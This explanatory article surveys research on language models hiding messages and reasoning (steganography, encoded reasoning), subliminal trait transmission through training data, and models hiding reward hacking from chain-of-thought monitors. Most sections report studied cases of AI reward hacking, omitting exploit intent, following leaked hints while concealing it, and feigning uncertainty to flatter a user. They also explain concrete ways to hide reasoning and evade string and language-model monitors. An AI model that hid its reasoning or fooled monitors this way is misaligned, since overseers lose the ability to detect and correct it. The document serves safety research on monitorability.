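# Fine-tuning language models for steganography and hidden trait transmission

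## What are hidden messages, hidden reasoning and hidden trait transmission?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that observers don't notice it exists. Cryptography instead scrambles a message's content, but anyone can still see that the message exists. People have long hidden messages in letters, pictures and sound recordings. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made ordinary prose a much better hiding place because they write fluently on any subject and can phrase the same content in many ways.

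The worry for AI safety is that a model might hide its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This gives developers a chance to catch a bad plan before the model acts on it, usually by using a monitor. A monitor is a program, a model or a person that reads the chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. Reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text would get past the monitor.

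A second effect, reported in 2025, involves training data. A model trained on another model's outputs can take on that model's dispositions, such as a preference for cats, even when the outputs are only lists of numbers. Here too, the text carries something a reader cannot see in it, but the mechanism has little in common with a secret code.

### How a choice of words carries bits

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score $l_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

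$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Usually several tokens have a fair chance of being drawn, because several continuations would serve the reader equally well. The same is true of whole sentences, so an answer to a question about tomatoes can open equally well with "Sure!" or "Happy to help".

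Steganography exploits that freedom. Suppose a sender and a receiver have agreed on a numbered list of 16 openings. The sender transmits $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, the equivalent of four yes-or-no answers, by choosing one of them. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) built this scheme in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They asked a model to begin its answer with the opening that matched a 4-bit message, and a decoding program then looked for the opening most similar to the first sentence it received. In another of their schemes, the model began by stating its age as a number from 0 to 63, which carries 6 bits but is an unusual way to start an answer.

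The 4-bit figure assumes that all 16 openings are equally common. If a model normally uses one of them nine times in ten and the other 15 share the remainder equally, the entropy of the choice, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, is only about 0.86 bits. A sender cannot average more than that per answer while keeping every opening at its usual frequency. Ignoring the frequencies still allows 4 bits per answer, but the rare openings will then appear far too often, and someone who counts them over many answers may notice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods that avoid this problem by leaving the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and, in effect, using the secret bits in place of the random draw that normally picks each token. These methods are separate programs with access to the model's probabilities. A model that hides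 something by itself has no such program and must do the encoding as it writes.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard scenario of the field goes back to the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who published it in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other and stops anything suspicious. They therefore need letters that look harmless and still carry the plan. Yan and colleagues call the prisoners Alice and Bob and the warden Eve, and describe the system as three procedures. One generates a shared key $K$. The second embeds a message $m$, given the key and the preceding text $\mathcal{H}$, and yields an innocent-looking text $s$. The third recovers a message $m'$ from $s$:

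$$\text{Embed}(K, m, \mathcal{H}) = s, \qquad \text{Extract}(K, s, \mathcal{H}) = m'$$

The scheme works if $m' = m$ and Eve suspects nothing. The ordinary-looking text is called the cover text. Older methods altered an existing cover text by swapping synonyms or changing the spacing, which left little room for a message. Newer methods use a language model to write the cover text from scratch.

In research on language models, Alice is the encoder, Bob is the decoder and Eve is the monitor. A model that hides its reasoning is both encoder and decoder, because it encodes information in its own text and uses it a few sentences later.

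A warden can alter messages as well as read them. During the Second World War, American postal censors reworded telegrams in case the phrasing carried a code. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and a reply came back asking "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the choice of word was a code. Today a language model called a paraphraser can do this job, rewording text to keep its meaning and discard anything hidden in its form.

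Classical theory measures secrecy by comparing the sender's texts with a known distribution of innocent ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that nobody can supply that distribution for a model's reasoning, and proposes comparing readers instead. A text with hidden content is more useful to an agent who can decode it than to one who cannot, and this difference should show in how the two agents act.

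### Prompting, fine-tuning and LoRA

Researchers get models to use hidden codes in three main ways. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) tried all three in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*.

In in-context learning, the prompt describes a task and shows a few worked examples, and the model follows the pattern. The model itself does not change. Schulz and colleagues described the code and gave two worked examples.

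Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate example outputs. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until those outputs become likely. Here, a program created the examples by inserting the code into ordinary answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model isn't given correct answers to copy, so it has to produce a behaviour by chance before training can strengthen it. Schulz and colleagues based the reward on the share of hidden values that a program could decode, and reduced it as a monitor's suspicion score rose.

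Both kinds of training can change all of a model's weights, but many experiments use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers in place of nearly 17 million. The rank looks like a technical detail, but it turns out to matter a good deal for trait transmission.

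### One sum, hidden three ways

Schulz and colleagues distinguish three behaviours that are easy to confuse, and one of their test problems, a running sum, shows the difference. The task is to add up numbers as they arrive one at a time and, after each one, record only the remainder when the total is divided by 3. For the numbers 5, 2, 9 and 4, the totals are 5, 7, 16 and 20, so the remainders are 2, 1, 1 and 2.

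In *steganographic messaging*, a model hides information it has already been given in a cover text, without computing in the hidden format. For example, a prompt might ask about baking bread and supply the remainders 2, 1, 1, 2, so the model has no arithmetic to do. The model answers in four sentences and encodes one remainder in each, using a bold word for 2, an italic word for 1, and no emphasis for 0.

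*Encoded reasoning* means reasoning step by step in a form a reader cannot follow, with no attempt to look innocuous. Suppose the prompt now supplies 5, 2, 9, 4 without the question about bread, and the model writes "sool dar dar sool", where "sool" stands for 2 and "dar" for 1. The text is obviously strange, but each word records an intermediate result that the model uses in the next step. To produce the third word, the model takes the 1 from the second, adds 9 and writes down the remainder after dividing by 3.

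*Steganographic reasoning* means carrying out a step-by-step computation inside text that appears to be about something else. Here the prompt supplies the numbers 5, 2, 9 and 4 and the question about bread. The answer may look exactly like the one in the messaging case, with bold, italic, italic and bold words in its four sentences. But the model has to compute each remainder as it writes, reading the previous one from the emphasis in the sentence before, while still writing sensibly about bread. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) similarly distinguishes two sub-skills, computing a hidden intermediate result and embedding it in a coherent cover text.

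A correct string of hidden remainders could come from either hidden reasoning or hidden messaging. A capable model can add four small numbers without any notes and then encode the results in its answer about bread, which amounts to hiding a message it made up itself. Schulz and colleagues therefore compare the model's final answers with those it gives when it has no room to write intermediate steps. They also corrupt one hidden value and check whether the error carries forward, as it should if the model is using its notes.

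### Two conditions, and a muddle over words

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call reasoning steganographic to a monitor if the monitor cannot detect it and the reasoning is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses its particular tokens to reach the answer.

Whether a message meets the first condition depends on the monitor. Skaf and colleagues used a simple check for forbidden strings. In a coin-flipping task that penalized "Heads" and "Tails", a model learned to write "R" and "L" instead. This evades a string check, but a person who knew the task would probably work out the code within a few lines. Schulz and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 for suspicious content and only answers rated 3 or lower count as covert.

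The second condition excludes text that the model does not rely on for its computation. If a model can reach the same answer with its chain of thought deleted, that text is not a hidden channel, though it may be empty or misleading.

Papers use these terms differently, which matters when comparing their results. Skaf and colleagues call the coin-flip behaviour steganographic. Schulz and colleagues call it encoded reasoning, and Karpov calls it ciphered reasoning, arguing that true steganography also hides the fact that anything is hidden. Roger and Greenblatt use "encoded reasoning" for steps hidden in innocent phrasing, which is close to what Schulz and colleagues mean by steganographic reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use "encoded reasoning" to cover codebooks, punctuation schemes and any other convention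 beyond normal meaning. Schulz's earlier *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses the term even more broadly, to include newly invented languages, reasoning hidden in subtle choices of wording, and concepts too alien for a human to follow. A headline that models "can learn steganographic reasoning" may therefore refer to a swapped pair of letters or to a computation hidden in a recipe.

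### Reasoning that misleads, and reasoning that never appears

A chain of thought is unfaithful if the reasoning it shows is not the reasoning that produced the answer. This can happen even when the text contains no encoded message. One common form is post-hoc reasoning, which Liu and colleagues define as the model reaching its answer before the chain of thought or early in it, then working backwards to a justification. In the running sum example, the model would settle on 2 and then write out an addition that ends in 2.

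Internalised reasoning is harder to distinguish from a hidden code. In internalised reasoning, the model computes inside the network while it writes. The text gives the model time to compute but doesn't store intermediate results, so a row of dots might work as well.

Language models can now do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures this ability by the time a human would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time with no chain of thought. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored almost perfectly on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and it relies on invented longer benchmarks that Astra is assumed to fail. Even the low end makes a clean chain of thought harder to interpret.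 The model may have encoded the missing reasoning in the text, or it may never have needed to write it down, and rewording the text can only help in the first case.

### Traits that pass through training data

Trait transmission involves a teacher model, which generates training data, and a student model, which is fine-tuned on it. In the basic experiment, which Nief and colleagues repeat from 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues, researchers tell the teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They filter out every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators, then use supervised fine-tuning to train the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but in some cases it names the cat as its favourite animal far more often after fine-tuning than before.

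Very little of the prisoners' problem applies to this effect, which researchers call subliminal learning. The teacher need not be trying to send anything, the two models have agreed on no code, and no one, including the student, decodes the numbers. Fine-tuning changes the student's weights so that it produces similar numbers, and the same changes happen to alter what it writes about animals. The name is a little unfortunate because it resembles the "subliminal channel" of Simmons's 1984 paper, which the prisoners set up on purpose.

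| | What is hidden | Who recovers it | What training is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | Information the model already has | A decoder that knows the code | Sometimes none, as a prompt can be enough; otherwise fine-tuning |
| Encoded reasoning | The meaning of the steps, though not the fact that something is odd | The same model, as it continues writing | Sometimes only examples in the prompt; otherwise fine-tuning |
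| Steganographic reasoning | The steps and the fact that there are any | The same model, as it continues writing | Usually supervised fine-tuning; prompting or reinforcement learning with an especially convenient cover text |
| Trait transmission | A disposition of the teacher | Nobody; the student's behaviour changes | Fine-tuning of the student on the teacher's outputs |

The last row describes the effect when it arises by accident. Nief and colleagues raise the possibility that a malicious actor could deliberately use it to plant a disposition in a model through data that looks harmless. The student would still need no key or code.

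## Can a model be taught a hidden code from examples?

The schemes that hide the most information don't require teaching the model a code, because a separate program encodes the message. Anyone with the same model and key can decode it.

### A program that replaces the dice

In normal generation, the software divides a line into segments, one for each candidate token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. It then picks a random point on the line and writes the token whose segment contains that point. A steganographic program instead uses a point that encodes the secret message.

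Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, hide messages in generated text using range coding, a data compression technique from 1979. Their simplest example hides a 16-bit message whose decimal value is 20,219. The program starts with a line from 0 to 65,536, the number of possible 16-bit messages, and divides it into segments in proportion to the model's probabilities for the next token. The first candidate token has a probability of 0.65, so its segment runs from 0 to 42,598.4. The message falls inside that segment, so the program writes that token, then divides the segment using the model's probabilities for the following token. Each token narrows the range of messages that could have produced the text, until only 20,219 remains. The receiver recovers the message by running the same model over the finished text and narrowing the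 range in the same way.

The simple version has two flaws. First, messages are whole numbers but segment boundaries usually aren't, so 42,599 of the 65,536 possible messages select the first token, a share of 0.650009 instead of the model's 0.65. The difference is trivial at the start but grows as the segments shrink. Second, the program uses the same number for every choice, whereas ordinary sampling makes a fresh draw each time, and this can leave detectable patterns. Yan and Murawaki fix both flaws by shifting the message's position along the line before each token, wrapping around at the ends, by an amount that a random-number generator derives from the shared key. To anyone without the key, the shifted position is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. The probability of writing a token is then its segment's length divided by the line's length, which is exactly the probability the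 model gave it.

The capacity is the highest possible without changing those probabilities. A token with probability $p$ cuts the line to a fraction $p$ of its length, and on average each token carries as many bits as the entropy of the choice. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Yan and Murawaki hid 5.93 bits per token and used 99.98% of the available entropy. At that rate, a 128-bit message takes about 22 tokens. Chat models are more predictable, but their answers still have substantial entropy. Roger and Greenblatt measured an average of 783 bits in Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to general instructions, enough to hide nearly 100 characters of plain text in an answer of about 1,270 characters.

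### What "provably secure" means

The usual measure of security is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of innocent texts, $P_c$, and the distribution of texts with messages in them, $P_s$:

$$D_{KL}(P_c \,\|\, P_s) = \sum_x P_c(x) \log \frac{P_c(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

The divergence between the two distributions is zero only if they are identical, in which case reading more text doesn't help the warden. Yan and Murawaki prove that their method keeps the divergence at zero for every token. Because the shifts come from a key and are not truly random, they also prove computational security, meaning that no detector with feasible computing power can do more than negligibly better than guessing. Three human judges, who read equal numbers of texts with and without messages, classified them correctly 47% to 51% of the time.

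"Innocent texts" here means texts that the same model would have written anyway, which may not pass for human writing. Yan and Murawaki explain that two gaps can give a sender away. The first is between the texts that normally pass through the channel and the model's ordinary output, and the second is between that output and what the model produces with the hiding program attached. Range coding closes only the second gap. For example, a prisoner whose letters home suddenly read like GPT-2 would attract attention even if nobody suspected a code. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) also questions whether matching a distribution is enough, since the divergence misses much of the complexity of natural language. But matching the model's ordinary output is enough to cause concern for the monitoring of AI systems, because a monitor expects to see text from a model.

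Researchers also use the label "provably secure" rather loosely. Yan and colleagues list six methods as provably secure in their survey, but two of them slightly alter the model's probabilities.

Reading the message back is the step that fails most easily. Sender and receiver need identical probabilities, which different graphics processors don't always produce, and the receiver's software must split the text into the same tokens as the sender's. Yan and colleagues still consider it an open problem to find a method that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, recovers the message without errors and needs little computation.

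### Hiding a text in another of the same length

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) presents Calgacus, a program that turns a denunciation of Julius Caesar into a recipe for roast boar with the same number of tokens. The denunciation can be recovered in full. Calgacus first records how highly a language model ranks each token of the secret text among the possible continuations. It then writes about something else, guided by a secret prompt, and at each position picks the token whose rank matches that of the corresponding secret token. An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop can do this for a paragraph in seconds. Norelli and Bronstein don't claim formal security, because they consider the assumptions behind the formal models unrealistic.

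The method depends on the secret text being predictable. Ordinary prose yields mostly low ranks, so the cover text consists mostly of likely words. A random string of characters yields high ranks and turns the recipe into gibberish.

Copying ranks also disturbs the probabilities, even when the cover text reads well. After the words "Gaius Julius", a good model gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, but the program writes "Caesar" only if the next rank on its list is 1. In a magazine article that Norelli and Bronstein analysed, only about 40% of the tokens had rank 1. The cover texts are therefore usually less probable than the originals, and a language model shown both can usually pick out the original. However, a warden rarely has both, and the cover texts in their test were about as probable as real Reddit posts.

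The program does the hiding, so none of this shows that a language model can hide anything itself. The program works even with GPT-2, which can barely follow an instruction. The model never receives the message, and its weights don't change. It could not easily do the same thing unaided, because the words are drawn at random outside the network, after the model has produced its probabilities. To send a particular message by itself, a model has to learn which words to use and make each one nearly certain at the right moment.

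### Eighteen openings for eighteen elections

Roger and Greenblatt were the first to show that fine-tuning can teach a model to use a hidden code and benefit from it. Their task involved sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model had to answer political questions the way the user would, so it had to work out whether the user was liberal or conservative. To make that hard, they reduced the user's biography to a year of birth, an age, and whether the user liked or disliked the president elected at that age. The biographies covered the 18 US presidential elections from 1952 to 2020.

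In one example, the user was born in 1950 and disliked the president elected when they were 22. That president was Richard Nixon, a Republican elected in 1972, so the user counts as a liberal in this puzzle and the model should give the liberal answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo could learn to do this if it wrote out the steps. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that gave the answer immediately, it agreed with the user only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

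For the coded version, Roger and Greenblatt assigned an opening sentence to each election year. The one for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." The one for 1980 was "In evaluating my standpoint, I will weigh up the available information." They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples that began with the matching sentence and then gave the answer, with no visible reasoning. For the user born in 1950, the chain runs like this:

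$$1950 + 22 = 1972 \;\to\; \text{“To finalize my beliefs…”} \;\to\; \text{Republican, disliked} \;\to\; \text{liberal answer}$$

The model does the addition inside the network and writes the sentence for 1972. By the time it reaches the answer, that sentence is part of its context, so it doesn't have to work out the year again. It still has to connect the sentence with a Republican winner and reverse the result because of the word "disliked", which remains in the biography. The opening encodes only the year, about 4.2 bits.

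With the code, agreement rose to about 80%, averaged over six training runs. Roger and Greenblatt tested each kind of answer on 1,000 new examples. As a control, they trained another model to begin with one of the same 18 sentences chosen at random, and it did no better than the model that answered straight away. So the gain came from the match between sentence and year, not from the extra computing time that any opening sentence provides.

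The 80% average includes two runs, out of six, in which the model failed to learn to use the code accurately. If those two runs stayed at 54%, the other four must have averaged about 93%. The code was very effective when the model learned it, but 2,000 examples didn't reliably teach it.

### Which codes can be taught

The demonstration shows that a model can use a code someone gives it, and can reach answers through the code that it could not reach directly. But the hidden reasoning was very limited, since the model learned a lookup table with 18 entries and used it once per answer. The experimenters chose which intermediate result to store, had GPT-4 write most of the sentences, and showed the model each entry about 333 times on average, over three passes through the 2,000 examples.

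Schulz and colleagues adapted their definition of steganographic reasoning from this work, but they write that nobody had demonstrated such reasoning before them. Their tasks require the model to update a hidden value repeatedly. When models learned this at all, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide a given message. A leading model of 2026 could probably solve the election puzzle without writing anything first, in which case the opening would contribute nothing.

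*StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, used supervised fine-tuning to train models on 18 schemes for hiding messages, all from the research literature. Training worked when the code depended on local choices between tokens. On two schemes that hide bits in the choice of words, the models got between 0.2% and 3.2% of the hidden bits wrong. Schemes that require control over a text's structure or its overall statistics were far less reliable, and several collapsed during training. The election code fits this pattern, since the model makes a single choice at the start of its answer. Larger models had no clear advantage on the schemes that worked.

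However, a model may be able to learn the statistical kind. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes a model built for this, with a few trainable layers added to a frozen language model. Training pushes the new layers towards output that looks statistically normal and hides as much data per token as information theory allows. This would build the outside program's function into the weights.

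Other later work fine-tuned models to hide harmful content or private data in ordinary text. *TrojanStego* (2025) and *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) both focus on private data.

### Using a code and finding one

In all these experiments, people designed the code or the training objective that produced it. Roger and Greenblatt thought that ordinary training might also create an incentive for codes, since it rewards correct answers and sometimes penalises the visible reasoning steps. But a model would first have to find a code by chance, because it gets no reward for matching the opening to the year or for using the opening to pick its answer until it does both.

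*Some negative steganography results*, Roger's follow-up from December 2023, describes two quick attempts to get models to find a code for a single bit. In one, GPT-2-large was given a colour, red or blue, and continued a film review. The reward depended on whether a classifier could identify the colour from the review alone. In the other, the prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the user was over 40. The experimenters repeatedly fine-tuned it on answers from which a classifier had correctly guessed the user's age group and in which GPT-4-Turbo had detected no obvious hint.

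Neither classifier did significantly better than chance, but both models learned to send the bit when they could do it openly. GPT-2-large learned to use colour-related words once its training examples contained some, and the age classifier exceeded 70% accuracy when obvious hints were allowed.

Roger warned that a couple of days' work by someone with little experience of reinforcement learning was weak evidence about whether codes emerge naturally, and expected a better set-up to succeed. A commenter objected that neither experiment included a case where a subtle code did emerge, so the failures might be due to the training rather than the difficulty of steganography. The reply largely agreed about the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment, saying that its improvised substitute for reinforcement learning was probably too weak.

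## Do models invent codes when training penalises their wording?

In Roger's two attempts to make a code emerge, the models had to invent one from scratch. A code should be easier to find if a model already reasons in plain words and training then penalises some of those words. The reasoning steps work from the start, so the model only has to find new words for them.

### Why a penalty could produce a code

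Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing a test that has a loophole. The model learns to exploit the loophole, which researchers call reward hacking, and writes about it in its chain of thought. The developer then adds a monitor that cuts the reward whenever the reasoning mentions the loophole. If the exploit is simple, the model can stop mentioning it and keep using it. But if the model has to write out several steps to carry out the exploit, it earns the most reward by writing them in a form the monitor doesn't recognise.

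*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a companion account of the experiments by Skaf and colleagues, describes this as a plausible route to hidden reasoning. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer is only trying to stop the cheating.

Skaf and colleagues tested the idea without any cheating. They took ordinary reasoning tasks, picked out strings of characters that the model normally relied on in its reasoning, and penalised them. The prompt didn't ask for a code, so the only incentive to use one came from the reward:

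$$R = R_{\text{task}} - P(n)$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty $P$ grows with $n$, the number of banned strings in the chain of thought. For one of the tasks, the companion account gives the penalty as

$$P(n) = 1 - e^{-0.075\,n}$$

The penalty is about 0.89 for thirty banned strings and about 0.07 for one. It never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer. The curve is steepest near zero, so removing the last banned string reduces the penalty about nine times as much as going from thirty to twenty-nine. Training therefore still gives a model that has removed most of the banned strings a good incentive to remove the rest.

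### Multiplication, coins and other people's beliefs

In the multiplication task, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had to break a product into smaller ones and add up the results. The companion account describes three typical runs. In the first, the experimenters banned only the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. In the second, they also banned "times" and several other words and symbols, and the model switched to the typesetting command for a centred dot. In the third, they asked ChatGPT for synonyms and banned about 70 strings, and the model used a character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk but that computers store as a different symbol.

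Anyone could still follow the arithmetic, so the model had found gaps in the list and did not need a code. The same thing happened in a logic puzzle about imaginary creatures, where the model wrote "tumpsus" when "tumpus" and its plural were banned.

The result was different in the coin task, where the model had to track which side of a coin was facing up through a series of flips. The penalty covered "Heads", "Tails", "H" and "T", which have no obvious synonyms, and the model usually replaced them with arbitrary letters. In several runs it wrote "S" for heads and "D" for tails. Other pairs, such as "P" and "D", appeared once each. In one run the model again used lookalike characters, this time for "H" and "T".

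The third task involved theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. Reasoning about such a problem requires telling the characters apart, normally by name. When Skaf and colleagues penalised some names, the model replaced them with substitutes. It then also replaced names that had never been penalised in training. It had apparently learned to encode names in general, although learning a substitute for each penalised name would have been enough to avoid the penalty.

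This is the most worrying of the three results for developers, because penalising a few phrases as examples of bad reasoning may hide the whole category from them, including phrases they never thought to penalise.

### Whether the model uses the letters

Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model used the odd letters in its text to track a coin, or did the tracking inside the network. The model had learned to write "R" for heads, "L" for tails and "S" when the coin stayed on the same side. The researchers wrote the beginning of its answer and let the model continue.

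| Text supplied at the start of the answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| The label for the first flip, without a letter | 98% |
| The label and the letter "R" | 56% |
| The label and the letter "L" | 55% |

The second row shows that the interruption itself did no harm, so the fall in the other two came from the letter. A fixed "R" is right in roughly half the problems. In the rest it gives the model a wrong starting state, which carries through the later flips. A model that relied completely on the letter would therefore get about 50% right, the same as guessing, and 55% or 56% is close to that. According to the companion account, a fixed "S" lowered accuracy to 50%, and in the answers that were read, the model seemed to continue from the supplied letter as if it were correct.

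So the model uses the letters, at least in the sense that it follows them when they are wrong. Schulz and colleagues caution, about a similar test of their own, that corrupting a value shows only whether the model follows the text or its internal computation when the two disagree. A model might be able to track a few coin flips without notes and still defer to its notes when it has them.

### How much help the training needed

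According to the companion account, these results were difficult to obtain. With the final settings for the coin task, only one of three runs produced a model that answered correctly and avoided the penalty. Other runs got stuck with the model writing just "H" or "T" for each flip, even though changing "H" to almost any other letter would have earned a higher reward.

The obstacle was exploration, since the models rarely tried an arbitrary letter. Three observations support this explanation. When the prompt suggested writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, the model learned to do so quickly and reliably. When the experimenters added coded answers to the training batches, learning sped up as the share of such answers rose. In the successful runs, the reward often stayed flat for a while and then jumped, as if the model had found a code by chance and needed little further training to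 use it.

The experimenters also designed the training to make a code more likely. They applied no penalty for the first ten steps, so the model could learn the task. They then banned the full words and, after twenty steps, the single letters too. Without these stages, the model could avoid the penalty by writing hardly any reasoning, which ruined its answers. They also increased the reward for varied output, because earlier models had become so predictable that they stopped producing anything new. The account doesn't establish which of these measures mattered.

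Karpov expects this difficulty in general, because a model has to learn encoding and decoding together. The coin task makes learning both about as easy as possible. The model already writes a state and reads it back, and a new letter in the same position on the line is not hard to interpret. If a code replaced the whole layout of the reasoning, the model would not have that familiar position to help it read the new symbols.

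These results do not rule out invented codes in larger models. The companion account mentions quick trials with a 7-billion-parameter model, which behaved much like the smaller one. But leading developers train far larger models on many more samples, which gives a model more chances to find a code by accident, even if such accidents are rare.

### A monitor that can read

A string filter is easy to evade. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, from October 2025, describes an experiment that used a language model as the judge instead. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for reasoning that did not look like mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each chain of thought from 0 (ordinary working) to 1 (gibberish). Text with most of its vowels removed scored 0.41.

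The system prompt openly encouraged the model to find a code, telling it that its reasoning could be weird and didn't have to be understandable. The text also didn't have to look innocent. Even so, the model never found a way to reason that was both illegible and useful.

When the rater had a simple prompt, the model learned to write a long stretch of nonsense, which raised the rating, followed by a readable solution that produced the answer. The experimenter then wrote a stricter prompt telling the rater to judge only the lines that looked most like mathematics. Against this rater, the model produced useless gibberish, even after training ten times as long as it had needed to fool the simple one. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps, or roughly a billion generated tokens.

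Where a run got stuck depended on the reward. Some versions rewarded illegible text even when the answer was wrong, and the model settled into gibberish. Another version gave no reward unless the answer was correct, and the model kept its reasoning readable. In both cases, the model failed to learn to make its reasoning gradually less legible while keeping the mathematics working at each step.

The experimenter advises treating the negative result with great caution because the model was weak and the search over training settings was incomplete. One commenter estimated that a model of this size was between ten and a thousand times too small to develop such a code. The order of events is still informative, because in this experiment, as in the multiplication task, the model found a flaw in the monitor before it found a code.

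### Hidden messages between models

Training can also penalise what one model tells another. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2024) studied collusion between language models in *Hidden in Plain Text*, which Schulz and colleagues cite as showing that steganographic messaging can emerge from reinforcement learning against a monitor. The election code, by contrast, came from the experimenters.

The result covers only messages. The companion account to Skaf and colleagues suggests that this kind of pressure may become common, since developers increasingly train several copies of a model to cooperate, or train one model to leave notes for itself when a task is too long for its context window. A monitor that penalises the content of those notes would give the model an incentive to disguise them.

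Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to deliberately train models to develop covert codes. They tested whether models would hide information when prompted to. They also tested whether models would intend to hide their reasoning, and succeed, in realistic scenarios where hiding would be useful but nobody had asked for it. The models' abilities were rudimentary, both in how much they could hide and in how well they hid it. Explicit instructions for an algorithm markedly increased how much they could hide.

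This fits the results with "Sun" and "Moon". The models were much better at carrying out a scheme than at inventing one, which suggests that a person supplying a code is a more immediate danger than a model inventing its own. Karpov also draws that conclusion, and considers misuse of openly available models the more likely threat.

### When the intention disappears from the text

A model does not need a code if it can misbehave without writing about it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model at OpenAI against a monitor that read its chain of thought. The model stopped writing down the penalised intentions but continued reward hacking. In one example, it made up reasons for not implementing a unit test.

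Schulz and colleagues point out that nobody showed that the model needed the suppressed reasoning for the computation. The companion account makes the same point about the hacks, which the model could apparently carry out without writing down the plan. The experiment therefore shows that training pressure can stop a model's text from reflecting its behaviour, but not that the model encoded the missing reasoning.

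Several groups repeated the result in 2026 on open-weight models. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces it in two programming environments, one in which an honest solution exists and one in which only hacking earns the reward. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model difficult mathematics problems with flawed marking that counted any negative number as correct. A monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs that it was exploiting the flaw. The model learned to write genuine-looking mathematics and then give an answer that relied on the flaw. Under the penalty, it mostly left out the steps that would reveal the exploit, although one run showed what Anwar and colleagues call a weak form of steganography.

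The habit also spreads to tasks outside the training. In *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks*, published in May 2026, two small Qwen3 models answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked hints, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The prompt told the models to ignore the hints, but the reward favoured answers that followed them, and a monitor penalised any admission of this. After training on three such tasks, the models also followed the hints in a fourth, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning.

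The models left out the hint in several ways. Sometimes a model wrote as if confused by the question and then "guessed" the rewarded answer. Sometimes it wrote about something almost irrelevant, such as the prompt's grammar. Other chains of thought looked normal but never mentioned the hint. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs. The effect weakened, and sometimes failed to appear, when the experimenters removed the tags that had marked the hints during training. The models could also follow a hint without any reasoning, so this is again a case of omission.

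### Pressure that never touches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model can learn to obfuscate its reasoning even when training penalises only the final output. This can happen in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may apply the same style to its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Second, the output follows the chain of thought, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

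This effect also appeared in the experiments with leaked hints. The experimenters penalised only the summary shown to users, but the models stopped mentioning the hints in their reasoning as well. On a question about first aid for burns, far outside the training tasks, one model pretended to be unsure and then chose essential oils, the treatment the user believed in.

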